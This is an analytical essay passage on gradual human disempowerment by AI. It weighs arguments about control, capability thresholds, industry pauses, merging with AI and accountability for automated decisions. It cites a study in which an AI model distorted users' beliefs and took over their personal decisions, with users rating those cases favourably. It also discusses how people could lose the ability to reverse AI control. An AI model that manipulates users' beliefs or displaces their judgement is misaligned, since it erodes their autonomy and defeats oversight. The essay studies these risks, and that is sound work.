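If a healthy state tried to repair a failing economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only shifts the burden to the government, because everything would rest on it continuing to care about its citizens.

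*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people delegate decisions all the time and that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. The existential danger arises when people permanently lose the means to revise what they have delegated. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights is still in control if its council can replace the system.

### Would the owners lose control too?

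*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts much of the argument but doubts that *everyone* would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, companies can easily copy them, so competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. Humans with most of the money would still decide which culture gets funded.

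Another question in the notes is why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control. If AI were well aligned, meaning it reliably did what people wanted, these leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and help them coordinate. The notes include a guess that universal disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

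This is a strong objection to saying that all of humanity would lose control, but if a few thousand owners keep control, nearly everyone else has still lost it. Formal ownership can also outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he doesn't decide how to spend them. But people noticed when English kings were losing that power, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and drove another from the throne.

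The notes also argue that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good for them. That may be true of many decisions, but even an excellent decision-maker can misjudge what people will want in twenty years, so people have a reason to keep the power to take those decisions back.

The notes suggest that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with AI's help. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* lists relying on future aligned AI as one way researchers avoid the problem. Waiting is reasonable if the symptoms appear early and people recognise them.

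### Would anyone notice?

Some early signs might look like good news. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by economists' simulations, in which machines gradually take over every task. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers could be earning more than ever just before their labour loses most of its value.

People may also like AI help that weakens them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write in romantic messages, word for word, and when to send them. Some people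 who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated these cases more favourably than average, so user approval is a poor way to detect them.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and the apparent rise might reflect a change in who sends feedback. When the paper appeared, its first two authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as a loss of power; someone who can't navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where she wants.

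*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which institutions get worse at exercising judgement each time an AI system bypasses the people in them. Those people keep their votes and official powers, but eventually they lack the expertise and standing to challenge the system's decisions. This outcome could be as bad as a sudden takeover, because people would be just as unable to reverse it.

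Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include the feedback that speeds up society's slide into ruin but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and countries that choose another path. He makes the same complaint about a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms gradually build up until society collapses. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

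Jedlička also argues that expectations can cause sudden change. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval before anyone has built it. He calls this a "social singularity". A gradual technical process could therefore still produce an abrupt political event.

He is right that people would probably resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider this, but expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. Who is right may depend on when people resist, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People therefore have the most power early on, when they have the least reason to object.

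### Drawing a line on a smooth curve

People can use thresholds to decide when to act even if nothing dramatic happens. Kelly showed that an exponential curve has no special point, but a threshold can be useful without marking one. A driver with 0.081% alcohol in her blood is hardly more dangerous than one with 0.079%, yet a limit of 0.08% lets drivers, police and courts agree on what counts as too much. Roden points out that evidence of danger tends to appear late, which is a reason to agree on the threshold in advance.

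AI developers already use capability thresholds, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical", and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The threshold gave OpenAI a definite point at which to act, even if Astra's capabilities had improved gradually. OpenAI still began releasing Astra on 3 September.

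Many people in the industry want the option of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It pointed out that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one such tool in November. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he wants companies to agree on a limit for "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. They would not go past the limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing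 among four equally likely words.

According to Under30CEO, OpenAI's scores fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity as usually defined can't be less than 1, so these figures must use another scale, perhaps its logarithm. Pachocki hasn't named a first limit, and no company is bound by one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued. Amodei also called for federal laws that would require a risk assessment before each new model is trained, let a regulator block dangerous releases, and place independent assessors inside AI companies. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed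 flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

Such a limit needs an agreed scale, but Evans and colleagues deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly track performance on the tasks people care about. Better reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

A threshold for release has a different weakness, because holding back finished models doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside a company, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. The article also questions the common fear that any American slowdown would give China the lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies released models later,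 Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. These estimates are uncertain, but they make it seem less likely that slowing down would cost the United States its lead.

Even a perfect test of each model could miss gradual disempowerment, which might come from many systems that are each safe on their own. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring society as well, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Deciding what level is too high would be hard. A government agency could instead switch off its AI for a week to find out whether its staff could still do the work.

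### Who gets to merge?

So far, companies have mostly set their own thresholds. The philosopher Émile Torres doubts that they should decide humanity's future. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, published in The Nation, Torres asks who will own the computers that run digital minds and who will be allowed to merge with AI. Torres accepts that people have used technology since the first stone tools, but distinguishes technologies that improve human life from those that would replace humans with digital successors.

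Torres quotes Altman's claim that "the merge happens slowly". This way of talking has political effects, because nobody ever has to ask the public for permission if a merger has already begun and has no decisive moment.

Torres predicts that the very rich will keep merger with machines to themselves. This is doubtful, because AI companies have generally wanted as many customers as they can get. Ownership is a much stronger concern, because an uploaded person would depend on a data centre as completely as a patient depends on a ventilator, and the data centre's owner could raise the price or switch her off.

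Torres also offers weak evidence that the merge has begun. About two thirds of a class of 350 students said they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment. Many of them may have been thinking of the same few people, and handing in a chatbot's essay isn't the same as merging with the chatbot.

Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, argues that grand visions of the future draw attention away from present political struggles. In his view, questions about network security turn into talk of superintelligence, arguments over who gets healthcare into promises of immortality, and arguments over welfare into promises of limitless abundance. He also objects to calling something an "enhancement" without saying who it is for, what purpose it serves and what is lost. For example, training that makes someone a champion athlete may damage her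 health and rule out other lives she might have wanted.

Carrico is equally critical of conservatives who would protect a "natural" human by banning treatments that people want. He thinks both camps let a small group decide what everyone else's body should be like.

His scepticism about AI has held up poorly. He wrote that faster chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of sand or abacuses. One of his contrasts also no longer holds, because network security is the area in which Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level. But he is still right that even a correct forecast does not settle who should benefit.

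Critical posthumanists ask whose "human" the machines are supposed to surpass. Carrico, who shares their concern, regards the transhumanists' "optimal human" as a relic of the humanist ideal, which left out most real people. Herbrechter complains that the unelected heads of a few technology companies think they can decide where "we" are going. Humans have been involved with technology from the beginning, he writes, but this is "no reason to be cheerful".

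Herbrechter argues that the danger comes from the people and companies that want AI to have a life of its own, not from any desire of the technology itself. They are the right ones to hold responsible, but even good intentions might not make a superintelligence safe. A superintelligence could also surpass everyone, including the people humanists left out.

### Would enhancement for everyone fix it?

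Transhumanists often answer worries about inequality by proposing to give everyone access to enhancement. The sociologist James Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic governments should make safe enhancements available to all citizens instead of banning them. Kurzweil expects access to widen largely because prices will fall, as they did for mobile phones, which were expensive and barely worked at first. A ban might make inequality worse, because the rich could travel to countries that allowed enhancement.

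This is a good answer to Torres's fear of exclusion, and public vaccination and schooling show that wide provision can work. But people can have access to a technology without controlling it. Billions of people have phones, and hardly any have a say in how the software works. Some advantages also disappear once everyone has them. If all the applicants for a job have the same memory implant, it doesn't improve anyone's chances, but refusing the surgery would still put an applicant at a disadvantage.

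Universal enhancement would prevent the decline described by Kulveit and colleagues only if enhanced people remained about as useful as machines. No existing implant makes a healthy person cleverer, so such implants may arrive too late to help, even if they are shared fairly. Wide ownership of the machines would at least give people an income and some shareholder votes.

### Who answers for the decision?

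Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops a disabled man's payments. A company trained the model that flagged him, the agency chose the cut-off score, a second AI system approved the result, and a clerk who handles 300 cases a day clicked "accept". Hayles could describe this as a cognitive assemblage, in which people and machines share the decision, and that may be accurate, but the man still wants to know who can restore his payments.

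Corporations already make shared decisions. Evans and colleagues note that a corporation has its own legal standing and acts in ways that no single member fully controls. A court can fine a corporation because it has money to lose, and shareholders can dismiss its directors, but blaming an AI agent with no property or career would penalise nobody. It would also draw attention away from the people who chose to use the agent, which is Carrico's general complaint about treating technology as an actor.

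The clerk is the easiest person to blame, although she had the least power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It would be fairer to hold the agency responsible for its cut-off score and the company for its claims about its model.

The law could also require the agency to name an official with the authority to overrule the system and enough time to investigate complaints. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. The official might be unable to explain why the system had flagged the man, but she could still restore his payments and order the system replaced. If the agency could no longer function without it, she would have to leave it running, and anyone else it wrongly flagged would also have to complain to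 her.
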